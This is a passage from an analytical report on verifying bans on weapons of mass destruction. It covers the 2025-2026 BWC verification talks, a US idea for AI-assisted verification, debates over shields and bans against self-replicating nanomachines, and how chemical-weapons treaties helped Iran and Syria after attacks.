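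The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed that a further group, open to all members, work on verification; the Working Group itself isn't negotiating inspections. The new group would consider compulsory declarations, checks on and off site, ways to investigate accusations quickly, and perhaps a permanent organisation. The draft also encouraged countries to hold trial inspections with their industries. The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special one sooner. If all went well, governments might then be ready to decide on a verification system, about thirty years after they abandoned the last one.

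By February 2026 everyone agreed that there should be such a group, but they disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many others wanted a wider scope. Some wanted verification to cover whether rich countries share biotechnology for peaceful uses, as the convention asks. Others pointed out that the convention contains further prohibitions, and that a country would break one of them if it secretly supplied another's weapons programme.

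Delegations also disagreed over the phrase "legally-binding". Some argue that no effective verification system has ever been voluntary. Others reply that a binding core could have voluntary additions, so the new group should be free to study both. The United States was still raising questions about the phrase in August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), while India wanted any system to treat all members equally. According to the same reports, Iran and Russia were the two countries that had objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions.

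The hardest dispute is about trade. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment or microbes, and exporting countries insist on their right to refuse. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes these transfer controls as deeply contested. The dispute has little to do with detecting violations, but under the consensus rule it can delay agreement on everything else, much as it complicated the talks before 2001.

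At the end of the August session the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, announced that 93.5 percent of the text was "in green and yellow", meaning that delegations had agreed to it either in a formal meeting (green) or only informally (yellow). The verification section had also moved forward, after a Dutch diplomat found a compromise in the wording of the convention's own ban.

The percentage overstates the progress of the negotiations because it counts words, and delegations leave the most difficult ones until last. Countries can also withdraw their support for yellow text. On the first day of the August session, several refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in private. Even green text lapses if the report as a whole fails. According to a United Nations transcript, Meyer compared the process to climbing the Himalayas because the last steps are the problem.

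Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process could implode. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates were already wondering whether to work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of attacks, and it has no technology-sharing clause for states to dispute. However, it would be a poor basis for finding a secret weapons programme before an attack.

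The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. A meeting of all the convention's members was to follow from 14 December. In a message to the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The session's outcome was still undecided on the opening day.

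### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the US government had rejected the protocol. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and worry about the technical details later.

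The United States did very little to follow up. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a regular participant in the convention's meetings, records that it published no plan and gave the working group no paper on the subject. Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic for discussion.

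Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He did not discuss verification until his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking but did not mention AI. The speakers avoided a question about how to test whether such a system worked. Guthrie's daily reports on the August 2026 session record several American objections to the draft but no American proposal for AI.

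Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests starting with material already available. Software could translate the annual reports and compare them with budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. It might detect, for instance, that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing. A similar gap led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov to guess in 1942 that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb, after their papers on nuclear fission disappeared from the journals. A human analyst would check each lead, and governments could then ask the country concerned for an explanation. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial.

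This could be useful, especially for small countries that have no intelligence service to do the same work. AI could also help inspectors plan a visit or compare a plant's purchases with its output, roughly as UNSCOM did by hand in Iraq.

The main obstacle is that secret programmes leave little public data. Of the 113 countries that submitted annual reports in the latest count, 74 kept them from the public. A system that used only open sources would allow monitoring of most of what Sweden or Canada does but very little of what North Korea does, so it would tend to flag the countries that hide least. It would probably have worked poorly on the Soviet programme, whose institutes published some genuine research as cover and bought their equipment from a state that disclosed nothing.

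Wider searches would also produce more false alarms. Suppose AI let monitors examine 20,000 laboratories instead of 2,000, but the number of cheats stayed at 20. With the error rates of the earlier example, the system would flag 18 cheats and 999 honest laboratories, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged laboratories would be cheating. That may be tolerable if analysts can dismiss most flags in a few minutes with public information, but it would be dangerous if a government published the list.

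DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a violator could use the same software that detects anomalies to learn how to avoid them. They also warn that a government could fabricate health data to accuse a rival of breaking the treaty. Countries would therefore want to know who ran the system and how it reached its conclusions, and few would accept a finding from a model controlled by an American company or a Chinese ministry.

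AI can't give inspectors a right of entry either. If it flagged a laboratory and the host government refused to explain, the other members could still only request consultations or complain to the Security Council. The Georgetown article accepts that no software can create a verification system that the members haven't agreed to. They would have to agree on access, secrecy and response, which they failed to do in 2001.

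## Proposed shields and bans against self-replicating machines

Governments have not yet agreed on inspections even for pathogens, which already exist. Self-replicating machines are still hypothetical, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could build one. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in the early 2000s that tiny robots would never be able to assemble matter atom by atom, as the most frightening scenarios require. The proposals for shields and bans address the possibility that he was wrong, since otherwise there would be nothing to defend against.

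### Drexler's arithmetic

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined an *assembler*, a machine smaller than a bacterium that would use arms to join molecules according to stored instructions. An assembler with instructions for making all its own parts would be a replicator. Drexler supposed that it contained a billion atoms and could place a million a second. At that rate, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, about as fast as bacteria divide in good conditions.

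A single machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but if every copy also made copies, the number would double 36 times in that time, to about 69 billion (2³⁶). Drexler calculated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

Living things contain plenty of the materials and energy that replicators would need. Drexler warned that tough replicators able to digest almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario that became known as *gray goo*. He thought engineers could prevent accidents fairly easily by giving replicators a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or by making them depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Stopping someone from stealing replicators or building dangerous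 ones on purpose would be much harder. A state could use replicators as programmable germs, or to manufacture ordinary weapons at enormous speed.

### Why Drexler preferred a shield to a ban

Drexler rejected several ways of stopping nanotechnology research. If some scientists refused to do it, others would do it instead. If one country banned it, a more repressive one could take the lead. He found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising but still expected it to fail, for two reasons. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, so a treaty can define what it prohibits, whereas ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps that all have medical or commercial uses. Inspectors can also find reactors and missiles because they are large, but they could never be sure that no laboratory was close to making a microscopic replicator. Verification would require each side's experts to have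 constant access to the other's laboratories, which Drexler thought would make the rivals as close as partners in a joint project.

The objection about small steps is weaker, because a treaty can prohibit a product without prohibiting the science that leads to it, as the BWC does with biological weapons. The objection about hidden laboratories is much harder to answer, and the history of the Soviet biological programme supports it.

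Drexler's alternative was an *active shield*, a standing defence of vast numbers of microscopic machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, as white blood cells attack bacteria. A group of democracies would develop assemblers first and keep them contained. It would let the public use assemblers that could make only approved products, and thumb-sized sealed laboratories that destroyed their contents if opened. Engineers could use these laboratories to invent replicators and defences and safely test them against each other. They would test the best shields in Earth-like surroundings in space before using them on Earth.

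He had some grounds for optimism. Defenders would fight on familiar ground with stockpiles already in place, and they could have AI that designed a million times faster than people. Immune systems also show that molecular defences can hold out against molecular attackers. This is only partly reassuring, because immune systems improved over a billion years in which countless organisms died, whereas a shield for the whole planet might get only one chance.

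Drexler conceded that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a shield, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The threat would therefore exist for a time before the defence did. Secrecy and safe designs could delay other builders in the meantime, but he did not expect them to work forever.

Drexler's plan for a shield also amounts to a ban that one side imposes on everyone else. He assumed that the leading group would use a temporary military advantage to keep its rivals from catching up, so the shield would face only what someone could build in secret. He did not claim that it could win an arms race between equals. Other governments would have good reason to fear the shield, so the plan needs inspections too, though of the shield instead of the threat. Drexler suggested reassuring these governments by letting them inspect the designs of some shields and by offering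 the Soviet Union a part in the work.

### Heat and the time left to respond

Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wrote the first detailed study of how fast replicators could spread. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he considered machines that would consume living things for their carbon and energy.

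Freitas thought the simplest workable replicator might copy itself in 100 seconds, fast enough that the descendants of one machine could in theory consume all life on Earth in about two hours. Distance would slow them down more. Replicators that escaped from one place and drifted at roughly wind speed, 10 metres a second, would need about a month to reach the whole planet. If someone released them at a million evenly spaced places, they would need only 40 minutes, so an accident would leave much more time to respond than a planned attack.

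Freitas found a tighter limit in waste heat. Machines that take molecules apart and rebuild them give off heat, which he put at about 100 megajoules per kilogram. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by warming up and radiating more of it into space. The shortest time in which it could do so is roughly

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

where t is the time in seconds, E is the heat in joules and T is the average surface temperature in kelvin. The first term under the line is the heat the Earth radiates, and the other is the sunlight it absorbs. Charging 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter makes E about 5 × 10²³. If the surface warms by 4°C, to 285 kelvin in this simplified model, t is about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or some 20 months. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice anything greater almost immediately. Replicators in more of a hurry would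 make the planet hotter and be easier to detect.

| Average surface temperature | Shortest time at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Shortest time at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The right-hand column is for machines a thousand times more efficient. Drexler thought they might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design for one. If somebody found a design, heat would give almost no protection.

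The 20-month figure is uncertain even for inefficient machines. Freitas also estimated that burning all living matter would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat in his main calculation. If the replicators released only that much, the same 4°C of warming would last about four months.

Both figures also measure how long the destruction would take, so governments would have less time than that to prevent it. While heat limited the machines to a steady pace, they would consume about 5 percent of living matter a month in the 20-month case and 25 percent in the four-month case. If governments took three months to respond, the machines would already have consumed about 15 percent of living matter in the slower case and 75 percent in the faster one.

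In one of Freitas's examples, heat starts to slow the replicators only when they amount to 0.001 percent of living matter, or about 50 million tonnes. A single replicator doubling every 100 seconds could produce that mass in under three hours. Freitas therefore wanted satellites to watch continuously for local hot spots, which would appear before the whole planet warmed. Analysts would still have to distinguish these hot spots from forest fires and factories.

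Very slow replicators might escape detection by satellite, but they would give plants time to grow back. Freitas estimated that nature could replace between 0.4 and 10 percent of living matter a year, so machines that consumed less than that might not reduce the total. Monitors would have to sample soil, water and air to find them.

Airborne replicators that lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide would leave the least time to respond. In Freitas's example, instruments that can notice a 1 percent drop in sunlight would detect them about 3.5 hours before they blocked out the sunlight. Because the replicators would multiply exponentially, detecting them at a millionth of that level would extend the warning only to about 14 hours.

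Freitas proposed clearing replicators from the air with a fleet of tiny robots carrying nets, which could sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. The robots could finish after the sky went dark, because the replicators would by then be shading one another and multiplying much more slowly, and would take another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. But defenders would need to have the fleet in place beforehand, with 88 kilograms of robots at each of a million sites.

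Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect all the scenarios he examined early enough for defenders to act. His calculations support the claim about detection more strongly than the claim about defence. Governments already have infrared satellites, but nobody can make the defensive robots, which would require much the same technology as the replicators.

### Joy, Kurzweil and the danger of the shield

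Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought Drexler's proposed shield against self-replicating machines could be as dangerous as an attack by them. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he wrote that nothing could prevent the shield from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself".

Freitas estimated that, in his most ambitious form of monitoring, about 10²¹ microscopic robots could examine every plant and animal cell on Earth, some 3 × 10²⁶ cells, about once a year. If they wrongly destroyed one healthy cell in a trillion, they would kill 3 × 10¹⁴ cells a year. That is about as many as three human bodies contain, but the losses would be spread across all of life and nobody would notice. It would be far worse if the robots' software mistook a species of grass for a threat, because every robot would make the same mistake.

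Other governments might also see little difference between this shield and an invasion. The shield's owner would have machines inside every living thing on their territory and could reprogram the machines to do something else.

Joy proposed *relinquishment*, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States had realised that such weapons were expensive to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would expose it to new threats. The same reasoning applies to replicators, at least for a country that expects others to copy or steal its work.

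Joy's other precedent, the BWC, is less encouraging, since the Soviet Union secretly broke it. He accepted that verifying relinquishment would be difficult, but thought it possible. Inspectors would need something like a verification system for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering companies and computer files as well as laboratories. People would lose some privacy, companies would have to reveal more than they liked, and scientists would have to report colleagues who broke the rules. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay alerted many campaigners to the issue, and that one group, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

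The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the danger was real but objected to the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nanotechnology was the product of many separate efforts to make things smaller, and that a ban on the whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. It would also deprive the sick of new treatments. He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and wanted regulators, police surveillance and technological "immune" responses to deal with anyone who broke it.

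Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that an immune response could work. They also copy themselves, yet he estimated that the damage they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers. He added that people would work much harder to stop a replicator that could kill them. This is a fair point about effort, but a computer's owner can wipe the machine and restore its files after an attack. Antivirus companies have learned from thousands of failures, and defenders against gray goo could not safely learn that way.

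Kurzweil later argued, in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, that the shield would eventually have to replicate itself to keep up with more sophisticated attackers. Freitas preferred defensive robots that could not copy themselves, so he wanted a large number of them in place beforehand. Such a stockpile can run out or be in the wrong place. A self-replicating shield avoids this problem, but it would itself be a replicator that somebody has to control.

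Joy remained unconvinced for some time, calling the shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it" (quoted in Freitas 2006, *Molecular Manufacturing*). By December 2003, however, he was saying that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start". The Foresight Institute welcomed this remark in *Bill Joy today*. Freitas took it as a concession, though Joy could want responsible researchers to stay ahead without wanting the shield.

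Freitas's main argument against a complete ban was that it would fail and would hold back the people most likely to build defences. He quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blamed an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets for German missiles later hitting London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany. That attributes a lot to one law, given everything else that happened in Germany and Britain over the following seventy years. But the general worry is reasonable, because a ban may stop only honest laboratories.

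Freitas did support a narrower ban. In 2000 he had called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage for materials and copy themselves, with exceptions for biology and computer simulations. He and Kurzweil agreed with Joy that some machines should never be built. They disagreed about how much other research a ban should cover, and whether anyone should build a defence in case the ban failed.

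### The case for agreements

Joy and Kurzweil wrote mostly about accidents and small groups, but Mark Gubrud had already argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that war between states was the greater danger. He thought killer germs would make poor military weapons, because they would endanger their makers and probably be easy to defend against. He worried instead about factories that could make more factories. A country that had them could multiply its arsenal at very little cost, so two evenly matched rivals would each fear starting to arm too late. Once both had armed, whichever struck first might have the advantage, especially at sea and in space.

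Such factories would also let a country break out of any treaty faster. Suppose a treaty allowed two rivals only small forces, and one secretly began doubling its arsenal every week. It would have a hundred times its permitted force in less than seven weeks, so inspectors who came every two months could miss the whole build-up. The treaty would have to limit the factories as well as the weapons.

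Unlike Drexler, Gubrud doubted that one group could get far enough ahead to impose order, because he expected several industrial countries to reach the technology at about the same time. Even a country with a lead of a few years would probably hesitate to attack rivals that had nuclear weapons. If he is right, nobody will be able to build Drexler's shield from a position of unchallenged strength, and the rivals will have to negotiate.

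Gubrud wanted an international system that combined arms control, verification and collective security, in which states defend one another against an aggressor. He admitted that it would need unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if states kept threatening one another with force. His argument is stronger on why states would need an agreement than on how they would reach one.

*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply posted on an online forum in May 2000, likewise argued that better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons would come before any battle between microscopic robots. It also argued that Freitas's calculations, even if entirely correct, would not show that nanotechnology could be developed safely.

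Altmann has argued for *preventive arms control*, which means limiting a weapon before armies have it and depend on it. His 2006 book *Military Nanotechnology* concentrated on weapons that seemed much closer to being built than replicators. It proposed limits on several of them, including armed robots, very small mobile machines and firearms without metal parts. Some of these limits would be easier to verify than a ban on research, because an inspector can measure a machine or see whether it carries a gun.

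The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, drew up guidelines for replicators after a February 1999 workshop in California that Drexler took part in. Their central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The sixth draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), described accepting responsibility for such risks as "not optional", but the guidelines were still voluntary.

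Engineers have several ways to follow the rule. In the *broadcast architecture*, designed by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, machines carry no instructions and must receive them from a secure central computer. In the *vitamin architecture*, machines need a material that does not occur in nature. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle thought such methods could almost eliminate the risk of accidents. But these methods help only if the builder uses them. Kurzweil pointed out that a determined terrorist could get round such safeguards, and a state could too.

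The safest design has no free-living replicators. Instead, microscopic machines in a factory would make small parts, and larger machines would assemble them. A microscopic machine would be harmless outside the factory, and the Foresight Institute compares it to a light bulb removed from its socket.

Drexler came to favour a ban. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that productive nanotechnology needs no machines that move about, live off natural materials or evolve. Such machines would be difficult to build, and there would be little reason to build them. Drexler and Phoenix called for a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator. They considered weapons made in nanotechnology factories a more serious problem, best treated as a matter of military competition and arms control. Since 2024 Drexler has made broader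 proposals that combine defence with verification.

This change helps the case for a treaty because a factory machine differs from a free-living replicator in its hardware as well as its programming. In 1986 Drexler wrote that, with the right design, an ordinary assembler system and a replicator could differ only in their programming. Inspectors could not then tell the two apart by their hardware, which is the same problem they face with autonomous drones.

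According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas quotes, gray goo would have to combine five abilities in one tiny device: moving around, protecting itself from its surroundings, carrying its own instructions, breaking down whatever chemicals it found, and building copies of itself from them. A factory's machines would not need most of these. A treaty could therefore allow factories but prohibit research that combined all five, and inspectors would have something physical to look for.

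The center also thought gray goo had almost no military or commercial value, though a criminal might use it for blackmail and a reckless hobbyist might release it for the challenge. Governments should find it easier to give up a weapon none of them wants. But inspectors would still struggle to find a small hidden laboratory, and the treaty would do nothing about the ordinary weapons that worried Gubrud, which governments do want.

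### What exists in 2026

Engineers have built machines that can partly copy themselves, with a lot of help. In 2005 researchers at Cornell University demonstrated a small robot made of motorised cubes that could assemble a copy of itself, as long as people supplied more cubes. The RepRap, a 3D printer first shown in 2008, can print many of its own plastic parts, but people have to add the motors and electronics and put it together. In 2021 American scientists reported that clumps of frog cells could gather loose cells in a dish into new clumps. An AI program found a shape that let the clumps keep copying themselves for longer, but the copying still stopped after a few rounds.

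None of these could survive and multiply outdoors, and early forecasts have not all proved accurate. Joy wrote in 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. Kurzweil was more cautious that year, putting self-replicating nanotechnology at least one decade and probably more than two away.

Some prominent authors do expect AI to change the outlook. Rich (2024), reviewing a book by Kurzweil in *Robots in your veins*, writes that AI enthusiasts hold as a central belief that the technology's ultimate fulfilment will need microscopic robots in people's bloodstreams. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed nanotechnology among the ways a superintelligent AI might take over the world. Drexler had expected from the start that automated engineering would speed up the development of assemblers.

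The best evidence for this view comes from proteins. Drexler's proposed route to assemblers began with designing proteins, and one obstacle he described was that no computer program in 1986 could predict how a long protein chain would fold. AI programs can now do this for most proteins, and they help scientists design new ones. Three scientists won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work.

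The later steps are much less certain. A protein that folds as planned is still far from a machine that can place atoms to order, let alone one that can feed and copy itself outdoors. AI could help with designs and experiments, but it cannot make such machines possible if Smalley was right that chemistry rules them out. Living cells already copy themselves from materials around them, so governments have more reason to start with biological dangers such as mirror bacteria. Many of the air, soil and water monitors used for those dangers could later help detect machines.

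## What a treaty does for a state under attack

Monitors can tell a government that an attack has begun, but a treaty can't shoot down a drone or cure an infection. One objection to treaties is that they restrain only the countries that were never dangerous. The states most likely to attack may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the BWC. Members that comply may then face an attack without weapons of their own and with defences they neglected because they trusted the agreement.

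Part of this objection also applies to retaliation, which doesn't cure anyone either. Only defences work during an attack. Retaliation and treaties have to work before an attack, by making it less likely or smaller, or afterwards, by getting help to the victim and punishing the attacker.

### Five ways a treaty could protect

One benefit of a treaty is that it can leave fewer weapons to use or steal. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of them in 2023. Destroying weapons protects people only if owners declare what they have, and only for as long as it would take to rebuild them.

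Cheating on a treaty can also warn other countries of a possible attack. A country that openly builds a legal weapon may just be keeping up with its neighbours, but secretly building a banned one suggests hostile intent. If its neighbours detect the cheating within the breakout time and are willing to act on it, they can start buying antidotes or moving their aircraft.

After an attack, outside investigators can establish what happened and perhaps who did it. Other governments can easily dismiss an accusation that comes only from the victim. Investigators need to reach the site quickly, use laboratories that others trust and have permission to name the culprit. An attacker that controls the site can keep them out.

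A treaty may also oblige its other members to help the victim. This help works only if supplies are ready to move, the attacker's allies can't block the decision to send them, and they arrive before people die.

If a treaty's members punish a violator together, even a weak state gains some power to retaliate. This works only if governments care more about the treaty than about their trade or alliance with the violator. In Paxton's collection of essays, Amanda Moodie Muldowney points out that naming a violator also has drawbacks for the victim and other states, and she expects that building an effective system of penalties will take long, deliberate work.

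Investigation and punishment depend on each other to deter an attack. In the earlier example, an attacker that saw a 0.2 chance of being identified, and a 0.8 chance of retaliation if identified, expected to gain 46 from attacking. If a good investigation service raised the chance of identification to 0.6, the expected gain would fall to −2 and the attacker would hold back. But if the attacker put the chance of retaliation at only 0.1, it would expect to gain about 56 even with a 0.9 chance of being identified.

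### The clauses that promise help

The CWC makes the most detailed promise of help, set out in *Article X* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. A member can ask for help if it believes that someone has used chemical weapons against it, or riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, or that a state is threatening it with something the convention bans. This help covers detectors, protective equipment, decontamination, medicines and advice, but not troops or air defences.

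The OPCW's director-general has 12 hours to pass the request to members that have volunteered emergency help, and 24 hours to open an investigation. The investigation should take no more than 72 hours, though the director-general can extend it. The executive council then has a day to meet and another day to decide, by simple majority, whether to send more help. No country has a veto. Without an extension, the decision should come within six days of the request. If there is already enough proof of victims, the director-general can send emergency help at once.

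Six days is far too long for someone who has inhaled nerve gas, so the clause is probably most useful to a country that asks before an attack, as Ukraine did in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Seeks Protection Against Possible Chemical Attack* reported that the United States gave $250,000 to the OPCW's assistance fund and France gave $949,000. Together that is less than a third of the price of one Patriot missile. The promise binds every member but may not require much of them, since they can meet their duty by paying into the fund, agreeing to supply help on demand or declaring what they might send.

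Article X also preserves each member's right to develop and use protection against chemical weapons. The treaty doesn't require members to neglect their defences, so a country that does so after joining has made its own mistake.

The equivalent promise in the BWC is much weaker. Zanders (2018), in *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*, counts Article VII among the convention's more obscure provisions. Members must help a country that asks, but only if the UN Security Council decides that a violation has put that country in danger. A permanent member could veto that decision, even if it was the attacker. The clause doesn't explain how to make a request or what evidence to include, according to UNODA's *Operationalising Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention*. No country has invoked Article VII, as UNODA's *Assistance, Response and Preparedness under the Biological Weapons Convention*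 records.

Governments can help one another without Article VII, as many did when they sent doctors and laboratories to West Africa during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The clause creates a duty only when the Security Council agrees, and most countries would probably help in that case anyway.

Proposals in the current BWC talks would improve the procedure. The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 would give countries voluntary guidelines on what to send the Security Council, and a database would list mobile laboratories, medical teams and equipment that other members were willing to send. The draft also encourages exercises. These changes could save days in an emergency, but the Council would still have to decide, and no country would have to send what it had listed. According to CBW Events, the chair suggested in August 2026 that the 2027 review conference might put some decisions into effect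 immediately instead of leaving them until 2032.

Mutual defence pacts can bring armed forces to a victim's aid, which neither convention does. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each then has to take "such action as it deems necessary", which could mean anything from sending supplies to going to war. The promise is more credible than its wording alone would make it, because NATO members train together and station troops on one another's territory.

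NATO first invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the promise of collective defence can cover an attack by a private group. The number of drones that would trigger it is less clear. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO aircraft shot some of them down, but Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 instead of invoking Article 5.

Ukraine had no such pact. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. None of the three promised to fight for Ukraine. They did promise to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there. A country that gives up a weapon in exchange for promises should check whether its most likely attacker could stop them from being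 carried out.

### Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and used chemical weapons extensively from 1983. It had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons but doesn't require its members to destroy them, admit inspectors or help a victim.

Iran first complained to the United Nations in November 1983 and sent 15 more letters before investigators arrived, according to its UN mission's *Letter dated 30 July 2002* (2002). Iran was not neutral, but the letter quotes the UN's reports at length. In March 1984 four specialists found that aircraft had dropped chemical bombs on the areas they inspected. Iraq refused to let the specialists in. A second team reported in 1986 that Iraqi forces were responsible, and the president of the Security Council issued a statement naming them.

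No Security Council resolution from 1986 to 1988 named Iraq as the user of chemical weapons. Asadzade (2024), in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, explains that the United States and other Western powers saw Iraq as a counterweight to Iran's revolutionary government. The United States also gave Iraq intelligence that helped it plan the attacks. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed about 5,000 people. Two months later the Council adopted Resolution 612, which expected "both sides" to refrain from using such weapons. *Iran-Iraq conflict; chemical weapons use condemned in Security Council* records that the resolution also called for strict controls on exports to the two countries. By July another UN team had found that the attacks on Iranian forces were becoming more frequent.

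Better protective equipment helped Iran's soldiers, but Iraq then targeted civilians. Iran's leaders feared a chemical attack on Tehran or Tabriz. When Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire in 1988, he cited the country's inability to neutralise chemical weapons. Asadzade considers this a decisive reason for accepting the ceasefire, although Iran was also short of volunteers and money.

Iran therefore got an investigation and very little else. The investigators were good enough that Iraq could expect to be exposed, but it could also expect the major powers to do nothing. *Silent World Fuels Growth of Chemical Arsenals*, an August 1988 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the Geneva Protocol depended on the expectation of a harsh response, and that the system had failed in Iraq's case. The case is strong evidence against relying on a ban alone, but weaker evidence against the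 CWC, which added inspections, destruction and Article X a few years later.

The war also led to a permanent procedure for investigations, the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism. Any UN member can report a suspected chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can send a team without asking the Security Council, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. Teams investigated alleged chemical attacks in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, according to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations*. The mechanism is the only international way to investigate a biological attack, but nobody has yet used it for one.

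### Syria after 2013

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. A UN team already in Damascus to investigate earlier reports confirmed within weeks that sarin had been used, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. The United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal that Russia helped arrange, Syria joined the CWC in September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed the last of them by June 2014.

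That was a gain for Syrians, because the government could have used those chemicals, and Islamic State, the armed group that overran much of eastern Syria that summer, could have captured some of them. The treaty was only partly responsible, because President Bashar al-Assad signed it under threat of attack.

Assad's government hadn't declared everything. It also began dropping chlorine, which it could legally own for peaceful uses, and in April 2017 it killed more than 80 people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators blamed the government several times. In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint body of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. UNODA describes its mandate as unique among such investigations. The joint body blamed both the government and Islamic State, and Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the CWC's members, none of which has a veto, voted to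 let the OPCW identify those responsible itself. Arise News' *Ukraine calls for probe into suspected Russian use of chemical weapons* notes that the OPCW's team also found both sides had used banned chemicals.

Punishment was sporadic. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and bombed other sites with Britain and France in 2018. The CWC's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, when rebels overthrew him and he fled to Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had warned in UN News' *Accountability crucial to ‘truly relegate’ Syria chemical weapons to history* that leaving the culprits unpunished sent a message of impunity.

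The new government has cooperated with inspectors. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that inspectors had found chemical weapons Assad had never declared. In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that this was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs show how incomplete the original declaration was. They also show the value of still having an organisation with inspectors and a legal mandate when a more willing government takes over.

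### The Salisbury poisoning

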